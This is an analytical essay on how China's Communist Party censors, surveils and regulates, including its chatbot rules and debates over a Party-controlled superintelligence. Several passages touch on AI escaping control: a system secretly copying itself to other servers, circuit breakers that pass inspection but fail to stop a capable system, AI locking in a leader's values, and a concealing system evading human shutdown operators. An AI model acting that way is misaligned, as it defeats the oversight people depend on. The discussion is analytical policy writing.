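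The same researchers then ran an experiment in which their assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts, according to UC San Diego's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in the paper of the same title, report the same pattern, including for posts that criticised top leaders. They also set up a Chinese website to learn how censorship worked from the inside. The software company's staff were happy to help and advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

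The government also writes social media posts of its own. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi. Government offices had written more than 99% of the 43,757 posts in the emails, and almost none argued with anyone, although many people had believed that the government paid citizens half a yuan per post to argue with its critics. About 80% were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts. Hours after deadly riots in Xinjiang in June 2013, the district reported that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and Xi's "China Dream". The researchers estimate that the whole country produces about 448 million posts a year, though that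 figure depends on how typical Zhanggong is.

This research suggests that the authorities feared crowds more than insults. But the data come from 2011 to 2014, and the space for criticism has since shrunk. In 2020 a court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property developer, to 18 years in prison for corruption, a few months after he wrote an essay that mocked Xi as a clown. In September 2025 the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that spread pessimism, including the idea that hard work is useless. A despairing post about a job search is not a call to protest, so the rule that King and colleagues found no longer fully explains what the authorities censor.

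### Counting the Party's supporters

Surveys find very high support for the government. In the best known, described in The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?*, Harvard's Ash Center surveyed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86% to 93%, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 44% to 70%. The increases were larger in poor inland areas, where the government was then extending health insurance and pensions, so people may well have been responding to real improvements.

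Respondents may also have been wary of criticizing the Party, since they had little to gain from it and couldn't be sure who the interviewer worked for. Researchers try to get around this with list experiments.

Suppose an interviewer randomly splits 2,000 people into two equal groups and asks each person only how many statements on a list are true for them. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", "I have visited Shanghai" and "I like spicy food", and the average answer is 1.80. The other group sees the same three plus "I support the Communist Party", and the average is 2.45. Because the groups were chosen at random, the extra 0.65 must come from the added statement, so about 65% support the Party. A person who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two. However, the estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, and with groups of this size, chance alone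 could move it by about eight percentage points either way.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used this method in two surveys. More than 90% of people said they supported the Party when asked directly, but estimated support from the lists was between 50% and 70%. The researchers think even these estimates are too high, because people may still be afraid to answer a list truthfully. In the example, an opponent of the Party for whom none of the statements is true would have to answer "zero", which would reveal his opposition, so he might say "one".

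Most other list experiments also find that direct questions exaggerate support. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several, which put trust in or support for national leaders or the central government at 62%, 66% and 77%. The exception is an early experiment by Wenfang Tang, which found a gap of only four points between direct and hidden answers.

The method can also err in the other direction, because people who are bored or lose count tend to give low numbers on longer lists, which makes anything popular look less popular. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments on Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia and later warned that part of the gap they found might come from this problem. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) gives another reason for doubt. In recent experiments, Chinese people did not give more politically correct answers when researchers told them the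 Party was connected with the survey. But someone who assumes every survey reaches the Party would have no reason to change his answer.

My best reading of these numbers would be

 that between half and three quarters of Chinese adults support the Party. Many elected governments would be glad of that. It still leaves hundreds of millions of people who do not, though some of them may be indifferent rather than hostile. Nor can any survey show how many supporters would remain if they could read about 1989 or hear an opposition party make its case.

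### Economic gloom and the rulings on AI

Most of these surveys date from years when incomes were rising fast, and public sentiment has since worsened. Martin Whyte, Scott Rozelle and colleagues found that the share of people who said their family was better off than five years earlier fell from 77% in 2014 to 39% in 2023. The official consumer confidence index, on which 100 is neutral, dropped below 90 during the Shanghai lockdown in 2022 and was around 90 or lower for most of 2025. Unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 was 18.9% in August 2025. Freedom House counted almost 1,400 protests in the third quarter of that year, 45% more than a year before, many of them over unpaid wages.

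Chinese people are unusually optimistic about AI. In a late 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Both firms poll online, so they reach city residents with good jobs more easily than farmers. People who trust AI can also still worry that it will take their jobs.

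The authorities evidently share that worry. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case of a man who won his dispute with a technology company that had automated his job collecting map data and dismissed him. Just before Labour Day in 2026, a court in Hangzhou publicised a similar case, won by a quality supervisor named Zhou. His company had decided that AI could do his work, offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused.

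Under the Labour Contract Law, which so many people had commented on in 2006, a company may dismiss someone with ordinary severance pay if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. The arbitrators and judges held only that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and so did not count as such a change.

These rulings make it more expensive to replace workers but do not prevent it. Ordinary severance is one month's pay for each year of service, and a company that dismisses someone unlawfully owes twice that. For a worker with ten years' service who earns 20,000 yuan a month, severance rises from 200,000 yuan to 400,000. If software can do the job for almost nothing, the company recovers the extra 200,000 in ten months. It can also stop hiring, which would hurt the young people who already struggle most to find work.

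The rulings are weak evidence that China would slow AI down for the sake of other goals, though some Western commentators read them that way. Judges were applying a law from 2008, their decisions do not bind other courts, and employers pay the cost. The decision to publicise the cases is more revealing, because it was a warning to companies to be careful and a signal to workers that the state was on their side. It also directed workers to go to court individually. They still may not form an independent union, which might bargain over automation before the dismissals began.

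### Why officials answer

Officials might answer people because they want what the public wants, because their superiors reward it, or because they fear unrest. The evidence for shared aims is that a third of counties replied to a man who made no threat and that cities treated migrants and graduates alike. Most people who go into local government probably like to solve problems. But all the officials in these experiments were supervised. Counties send their leaders regular summaries of online complaints and grade staff on how they handle them, so even officials who answered a letter without threats may have replied partly to satisfy their superiors.

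Pressure from superiors is the best-supported explanation for why officials respond to the public. Officials replied more often when the writer threatened to complain to their superiors. Köhler and colleagues also found that Chinese cities answered more letters while their mayor was under consideration for promotion than after the decision. The drop suggests that the prospect of promotion motivated some of the replies, since a mayor's sympathy for the public is unlikely to fade so quickly.

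Three findings suggest that officials fear unrest: they respond to hints of collective action, cities with more strikes provide better service, and censors pay attention to crowds. But this fear is hard to separate from pressure by superiors, because a protest can ruin a local official's career. Chen and colleagues could not determine which motive was at work. An official may fear a protest because it could make him look bad to his superiors, interfere with his bribes, or create more work for him.

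Another explanation from Distelhorst and Hou is that the government answers letters so that people will keep writing them. Suppose a useful answer is worth 200 yuan to a shopkeeper, and writing a letter takes time she values at 60 yuan. She will write only if she thinks the chance of a useful answer is above 30%. If the chance is 43%, she writes, and the city learns that its tax office is demanding illegal fees. If it fell to 20%, she would stop, and the city would lose a cheap remedy for the information problem. Even a selfish government therefore has a reason to be helpful, though a weaker one if it could use AI to learn the same thing from her bank records and private messages.

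None of these experiments reached the top leaders. Researchers wrote to clerks about benefits that already existed, and could not ethically have asked for a free election or the release of a prisoner. The censorship results also leave the leaders' aims unclear, because private companies do much of the deleting under threat of fines, and King and colleagues found no evidence of whether someone in the government had set the rule about crowds or it had emerged from thousands of separate decisions.

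The best-supported motive, officials' concern about how their superiors will judge them, cannot apply to Xi, who has no superior and no promotion to win. That leaves his own aims and his fear of unrest. The November 2022 protests don't show which of these led him to end zero-COVID, because the policy was already failing when the protests began. The tiny pensions of retired farmers, who rarely protest, are a better guide to what the leaders give when nobody is pressing them.

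## How the Party uses and regulates AI now

Chinese police forces have spent heavily on making protests harder to organise, beginning with cameras and facial recognition software. Officials who fear a protest can also try to prevent it by settling the complaint behind it.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether this spending works. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, an automated database of world news. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people, roughly the province's entire population.

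Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a city and its surrounding counties rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this, the researchers used the weather, which police do not control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and visibility help predict whether a city will have some too. The researchers checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already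 owned more facial-recognition AI.

One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so conditions that would normally bring 12 extra incidents brought about nine. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that cities with more police AI had fewer extra incidents simply because they were better run.

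The true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. The estimate also relies on news reports, so if police got better at keeping incidents out of the news, they would seem to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues think censorship is unlikely to explain the result, because they found similar effects for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They also caution that China's stability does not yet depend mainly on AI.

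The companies benefited as well. In the two years after winning its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts gave companies money and access to police data, which they could use to build other products. Companies that won contracts from other government bodies in the same troubled places gained less. However, after accounting for the size of the company and the contract, the difference in the main estimate shrinks from about ten products to four and could be due to chance.

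Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) finds that authoritarian institutions still hold back innovation overall, other things being equal. Both findings could be true. Facial recognition suits a police state unusually well because the police own the photographs that companies need. Language models, however, learn from writing from around the world, much of which Chinese censors try to keep out.

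### Police, courts and prisons

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes what officials have bought more recently. In Pudong, a district of Shanghai, a "City Brain" tracks 150 "vital signs", such as emergency calls and rubbish violations, and reportedly connects to at least 290,000 cameras. One town there hired the technology company Baidu to build software that spots illegal parking and street sellers. The contract also required the software to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", but did not specify which crowds should trigger them.

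In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in February 2025, and many local police forces have announced similar plans for predicting risks and dispatching officers.

In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told every court to develop a competent AI system by 2025, though it said AI would only assist judges. Brazil's courts have also developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs, and two Malaysian states use software that recommends sentences. But in China, the Party controls the police, the prosecutors and the judges, and the state has not made a matching effort to equip defence lawyers. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so defendants had little chance of winning even before software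 began recommending sentences.

Some prisons have gone further. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who seemed angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. Officials in Fujian say they are using DeepSeek to predict prisoners' behavior from their messages, family backgrounds and risk reports.

Some of these systems may do much less than their owners claim. Vendors have reason to exaggerate to win sales, and officials to look modern. Ryan and colleagues did not check the claims in detail, and they describe the use of generative AI in the city systems as still at an early stage. Nobody has shown publicly that a language model has predicted a protest. The evidence for older tools is better. After the November 2022 protests against lockdowns, police traced and visited people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer.

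Software already scans huge numbers of online posts and deletes banned ones within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues reviewed show that companies still need people to supply political and cultural judgement. The law requires companies to censor their own sites, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI censorship tools and sell them to smaller firms. Competition in this market makes censorship cheaper. The state is funding models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian, for which the market is too small. These models could extend the kind of control that police in Xinjiang built with much cruder software.

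### How a chatbot learns the Party line

China's main rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. Services open to the public must uphold "core socialist values", twelve values the Party adopted in 2012, including democracy, freedom and patriotism. These services must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or that harms the country's image. Before launch, any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not cover models that an organisation uses only internally.

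A 2025 national standard, which Ryan and colleagues describe, turns these political demands into numbers:

- Developers must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They must drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "undesirable".
- They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When testers pick 1,000 at random, the model must answer at least 90% acceptably.
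- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but fewer than 5% of harmless ones, for instance about culture or history.

The last rule stops an overcautious company from releasing a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. Some of the 31 risks, such as racism and breaches of privacy, would worry regulators anywhere. But the largest group concerns socialist values, and a companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation.

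A model can pass and still say many forbidden things. If users asked a million questions a day that it should refuse, a model that barely passed might answer 50,000 of them. So companies also filter conversations as they happen. Baidu's chatbot ended a conversation when someone asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a common joke about Xi.

Ryan and colleagues showed 200 images to four Chinese models and two American ones and asked them to explain what each image meant. Most of the images concerned sensitive subjects such as the 1989 crackdown, the Hong Kong protests and Falun Gong. The Chinese models refused more often and left out more of the sensitive details. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL showed the strongest signs of censorship. Refusals were especially common when the researchers reached the models through companies based in Singapore, but they also occurred through American companies.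 At least some of the censorship is therefore in the models themselves. Qwen's descriptions of Tiananmen changed noticeably when the question was in Chinese.

Some of the evasive answers were not political censorship. DeepSeek's model was small and may not have recognised some of the scenes, and ChatGPT also toned down some of its answers. But in many cases the Chinese models mentioned caution or content guidelines in their written reasoning before they left something out. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested. The agency has an interest in that result, but Ryan and colleagues' findings are consistent with it.

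Users who download a model can undo some of this training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen. Offering such a version to the public in China would be illegal.

Censored models could also mislead the people who censor them. An official who asked a public chatbot how many workers had gone on strike in Sichuan would probably learn nothing useful. The 2023 rules allow the government to build an uncensored model for its own use. But an official would have to approve training it on banned material, and few would want to do that without clear permission from above.

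### Power over AI companies

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020 and accused China's banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ten days later, regulators stopped the initial public offering of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have raised more than $34 billion and been the largest ever. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Over the next year, the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it sold shares in New York, and banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion.

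Some of this was ordinary regulation. Alibaba had forced merchants to sell only on its sites, and American and European officials were also investigating big technology companies. But a Western company in Ant's position could have gone to court and kept criticising the regulator. By February 2025 the leadership wanted private companies to invest again, and Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting of entrepreneurs.

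The state also buys small stakes in companies that give it seats on their boards. In 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. He can't outvote the other two, but he can see the company's plans early and report them to his superiors.

The government also restricts travel by people who work on AI and sales of technology to foreign buyers. American newspapers reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a veto over any sale of TikTok that included the algorithm. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that Chinese engineers had moved to Singapore, the government reviewed the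 deal and later blocked it.

In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) lists chip design and large computing clusters among them. A social media account linked to state television said that foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. The controls would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or runs it on servers abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same account said that the companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release their models openly and license them overseas. The government is therefore allowing strong models to be released abroad for now, while keeping the power to block later ones.

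China's leaders are willing to accept slower AI development to become less dependent on foreign chips. In 2025 regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip and reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. Later that year Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, so these restrictions probably slowed Chinese AI in the short run. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, ran into repeated problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

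Chinese AI companies run their own laboratories from day to day, choose most of their own research, and compete fiercely. But a founder who built a system powerful enough to give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage could not realistically refuse to hand it over to the Party.

### What "controllable" means

In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's AI Ambitions* (2025), he described AI as a strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution, and said it brought unprecedented risks and had to be "safe, reliable and controllable". He also asked for "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software, by which Chinese officials mean technology that foreigners can't cut off.

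In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllable" may also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. A chatbot that never mentions the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but runs on American chips is controllable only in the political sense. A system that runs on Huawei chips is "autonomous and controllable" in the industrial sense even if it secretly copies itself to other servers, which is the kind of loss of control that worries alignment researchers.

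Johnson argues that the leadership already treats AGI as a goal, and thinks "safe, reliable, and controllable" means that the Party's priorities will shape the most advanced systems. Businesspeople are more open about their ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But the main targets of the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 are about using AI, for example in more than 70% of key sectors by 2027, and a government could set such targets without expecting superintelligence.

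Xi's references to loss of control are newer. Arcesati says he raised it in January 2026 when discussing future technologies in general, and that his July speech in Shanghai was the first known time he applied it to AI. She finds it unclear whether the leaders share the concerns of foreign alignment researchers. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is one clue that they might, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

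Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real but modest change in how Chinese leaders treat AI safety. They used to mention it near the end of their remarks, if at all, and treated the dangers of the models themselves as distant because Chinese models were behind. Now that the models are close to the best, Lu argues, Beijing also wants to look like a responsible leader abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing of what models can do before release. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful and presents Xi's words as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the problem. MIRI, an American institute that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, collected encouraging statements for this memo, so they aren't a balanced sample.

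Official documents from below Xi's level are similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the 2025 safety framework covered more risks than the first version, but that the Party kept its "unwavering focus" on risks from content. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), says that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework also calls promoting innovation the first priority.

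Not all Chinese experts treat the danger as urgent. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted in China Daily, wrote that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but made this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The leaders clearly know about the risk, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would give up a lead over the United States to avoid it.

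### Which rules bind the strongest models

China regulates what AI says much more strictly than what it can do.

| Rule or plan | Main concern | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rules (2023) | Political and other banned content, personal data | Binding |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Marks on AI-generated content | Binding, with penalties |
| Safety framework 3.0 (2026) | Many risks, including loss of control | Guidance |
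| Export controls (October 2026) | Technology leaving China | Draft |
| Safety standards (November 2026) | Risks from development to deployment | Planned |

Registration before launch is now mainly a check on content. Compliance Week argues that regulators could add tests of dangerous abilities without any new legal theory, and would only have to write standards for what triggers a review and what companies must submit. Government institutes already run some tests of this kind, but no published rule specifies which result would stop a release.

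Enforcement has followed the same pattern. In 2026 the internet regulator punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI, both made by ByteDance, for breaking the labelling rules (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as a main reason for the year's tougher enforcement. California, by contrast, has since January 2026 required the largest AI developers to publish plans for avoiding catastrophes, but its law does not regulate what their models say about politics.

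The Chinese guidance could matter more than its legal status suggests. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told state television that the new framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a standard to measure companies against. Chinese companies saw what happened to Ant and Didi, and they would be taking a risk if they ignored a standard the CAC could use to judge them. The 2025 framework already recommended circuit breakers under human authority. A company might install them to stay out of trouble, but it might also install something that satisfied an inspector and would not stop a capable system.

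More binding rules may be coming. Officials said in November 2026 that they were preparing standards for AI safety from development to deployment, though AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable. Such rules would be hardest to enforce on open-weight models. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers defend releasing these models partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and adapt them. But if a dangerous ability were discovered after release, the CAC could order every company in China to delete the model but could not remove it from computers in other countries.

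## The arguments over a future controlled by the Party

Few people have written at length about what the Party would do with AI too powerful for anyone to resist. Much of the debate has been on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites whose members worried about superintelligence long before most governments did. The heads of American AI companies, who have a commercial interest in the answer, have joined in more recently.

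### A comfortable future that misses most of its value

The most direct attempt is an October 2025 essay by OscarD, who judges a future mainly by how well everyone in it lives. If humanity settled space, that could include trillions of people, biological or digital. OscarD thinks three common objections to the Party lose much of their force on this scale. Persecuted minorities would be a tiny part of the population, partly because the Party would have assimilated them. The police might leave critics alone once nobody could overthrow the government. And superintelligent planners would be unlikely to repeat the Great Leap Forward. The average person might therefore live fairly well.

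But OscarD also thinks the best futures may look very different from anything people now want, just as a world without slavery would have seemed strange to most Romans. To find such futures, people need to be free to propose odd moral ideas and persuade others. Since the Party would not allow this, its future could be pleasant but still lack most of the value that was possible.

The Party's treatment of minorities matters more than their numbers suggest. The suffering of 12 million Uyghurs would barely change average welfare across trillions of minds, but the leaders who decided to remake the Uyghurs would also decide which kinds of minds could exist later and how to treat those that did not fit.

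OscarD's claim about moral progress holds up better. The Party has carried out moral reforms, such as the 1950 marriage law, which banned arranged marriages and concubines, but it rarely permits reforms that others start. In March 2015 the police detained five feminists for 37 days because they had planned to hand out stickers against groping on buses and trains. The Party also opposes groping, but it did not want women organising across several cities. British campaigners against the slave trade relied on that sort of organising. OscarD adds that Taiwan, with a similar cultural heritage, is far more open to new moral ideas, which suggests that the obstacle is the political system and not Chinese culture.

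One reader of the essay questioned whether the West would do better. The reader expected that after AGI nearly every worker and manager would be a copy of the same AI, or share its values, because that would be efficient, so pluralism would disappear whoever won. The reader also pointed out that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. A researcher who worked on an online survey replied that 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of American respondents had consistently endorsed making some people suffer unbearable pain forever. The gap between the countries may not mean much, because the researchers had to discard almost two thirds of the original sample. Neither public is likely to choose the values of a controlling AI anyway.

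Whether OscarD's conclusion matters depends on how much better the best futures are than a comfortable one. Someone who thinks health, company and plenty for everyone is already 90% of what anyone could hope for would see little loss in a future controlled by the Party. OscarD thinks the best futures could be astronomically better than that.

### Would a secure ruler relax?

OscarD's hope about the police is based on the assumption that rulers repress people out of fear, so a ruler with a decisive advantage could stop losing money and talent to repression. OscarD imagines tiny drones that could stop anyone who turned violent, leaving everyone else free to talk, but concedes that free speech is less valuable if it can't change anything.

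Dictators who have defeated their rivals have sometimes eased repression and sometimes increased it. Francisco Franco's government executed tens of thousands of opponents after winning the Spanish Civil War, but by the 1960s it had no serious rival and had loosened its censorship. Stalin had beaten all his rivals in the Soviet party by 1934, and in 1937 and 1938 his police shot about 680,000 people. Xi's record so far looks more like Stalin's than Franco's, though on a vastly smaller scale, because his largest purge and the internments in Xinjiang came after he had consolidated power.

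Victor Shih, one of the political scientists who found that economic growth did not win officials promotion in the Party, argues that the Party protects its power even when its survival is not at stake. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel this in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025), disputing the idea that fear of overthrow explains the Party's behaviour. He expects its leaders to reject a policy that would save lives if it also made scientists or banks more independent.

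If Shih is right, security would end only some kinds of repression. The police might leave laid-off workers alone when they marched for their wages, because the march could no longer grow into a revolt. But officials who want Uyghur children to grow up speaking Chinese have aims beyond preventing a revolt, so they would have no reason to stop.

AI might also remove the people who now soften repression. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what many people will do, but machines would have no such limits.

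A secure Party might well drop some petty controls, such as the censorship of jokes about Xi. I would not expect it to relax much beyond that, because insecurity is only one of its motives for repression, and AI would remove most of the labor and expense involved.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

According to one common account of politics, governments share wealth and power because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and because crowds can threaten them. If AI did the work and protected the government, both reasons would disappear, and even a ruler who wasn't cruel might stop sharing.

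In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a version of this danger in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. He calls it a tail risk and thinks AI might equally bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo reckoned that if up to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best systems, about ten AI minds would decide almost everything, and whoever controlled them would not need humans. Neither argument is specific to China.

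Oil states come closest to testing the argument, since their governments can live well without much work from their citizens. Equatorial Guinea found large oil fields in the 1990s and became one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor while the president's family bought mansions abroad. But Kuwait gives its citizens free health care, help with housing and government jobs, so a government that does not need its people's labour may still look after them. Fear of revolt explains part of the generosity in the Gulf, though, and a ruler guarded by machines could safely spend less. In 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on wages, housing and benefits.

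Kuwait also does far less for the foreign workers who make up most of its population. If the Party behaved like Kuwait's rulers, Chinese citizens might do very well while everyone else depended on charity.

Some people expect the Party to share more wealth than an American government would. In the LessWrong discussion *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI*, the commenter sammyboiz argued that American productivity gains had gone mostly to the very rich for 50 years, while China had its capitalists under control. He wrote that sharing wealth fairly mattered at least 100 times as much as free speech. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi does seem to believe in parts of the socialist dream, and cited the common prosperity campaign. But he considered Xinjiang and Hong Kong bad signs in a guardian of humanity, and he doubted that a country that calls itself socialist will necessarily share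 more. China's taxes and benefits currently do less than America's to narrow the gap between rich and poor, which supports his doubt.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, hopes for communism. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post in which Liu wrote that AI could lead either to communism, with much better lives for everyone, or to the world of the video game Cyberpunk 2077, where a few companies own nearly everything. He did not trust American laboratories to supply the best AI to everyone cheaply. He stopped describing communism after one sentence because he feared the censors would block it.

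### Making one leader's values permanent

A bad government does less harm if it eventually falls, whether because its dictator dies, colleagues overthrow him, crowds revolt or a foreign army invades. In a 2022 report on AGI and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered whether advanced AI could remove these causes of change.

Computers can store a detailed statement of someone's values without losing any of it, by keeping many copies and correcting any errors. AI systems that enforced those values would not age or need successors. If one began to drift, the others could compare it with the original and reset it. Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that if such systems also ran the army and police, and no rival was left, an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions, and possibly trillions, of years.

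A small change in a government's yearly risk of falling can greatly change how long it is likely to last. A government with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the government would have a 99% chance of lasting the century and would survive for 10,000 years on average.

Hua Guofeng tried something like lock-in without AI. In February 1977, five months after Mao's death, Party newspapers announced that China would uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. Deng's allies defeated this policy, known as the "two whatevers", in less than two years. They could do so because Mao was dead and the people who had obeyed him were free to change their minds. If an AI had commanded the leaders' bodyguard and kept enforcing Mao's instructions, policies such as the people's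 communes might still be in place.

Lock-in also requires a leader who wants it, and the Party has often revised its doctrine. In 2002 it formally opened its ranks to private businesspeople, whom Mao had treated as class enemies. A leader might therefore tell the AI to keep the Party in power and leave everything else open. That would allow better economic policy, but it would make permanent the rule OscarD objects to most, that nobody outside the Party may organise to change its mind. A vainer leader might also want his doctrine preserved. Xi put his "Thought" into the Party constitution in 2017, and an AI could preserve it exactly if told to.

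Amodei warns that several AI powers could balance one another abroad while each made itself impossible to overthrow at home. The Party could therefore secure its rule over China without first defeating the United States.

### Could fear of losing power make the Party careful?

All these arguments assume that the AI obeys the Party. Some writers think the Party's desire for control makes it more likely to develop such an AI safely, or to stop if it can't.

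Shih says the leaders are afraid that somebody, abroad or inside the Party, will use AI to undermine their authority. He points to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the Party's science commission. Ding said China must invest in AI but should not go all out before it knows where the brakes are. Shih expects the Party to put people in every agency and company that uses powerful AI, with orders to stop the AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has someone who can shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company does.

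Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, similarly warns that smarter-than-human AI could weaken the Party's hold on China, according to OODA Loop's *China’s AI balancing act*. He calls the contest to build it a "suicide race" because he thinks whoever wins will lose control to the machines. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* adds that he expects the US and Chinese governments to step in with safety standards. He says they would not need to trust each other at first, because each would ban uncontrollable AI at home to protect its own power, and both would then want to stop everyone else from building it.

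Oddly, this argument implies that the more power-hungry one thinks the Party is, the safer one should feel. The argument has some support among Chinese experts. At an event hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders, the Chinese AI scientist Zeng Yi agreed that rapid and uncontrolled AI threatens humanity, according to a transcript published by Pekingnology. He said that he, Tegmark and Xue Lan, a Chinese expert on AI policy, had all supported a joint statement on superintelligence.

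It matters what the people who can shut AI down are watching for. When Patel asked what would make them do so, Shih gave the example of AI producing Falun Gong videos faster than the censors could delete them. Anyone could see that happening, but a system that concealed what it was doing would give the operators nothing to react to.

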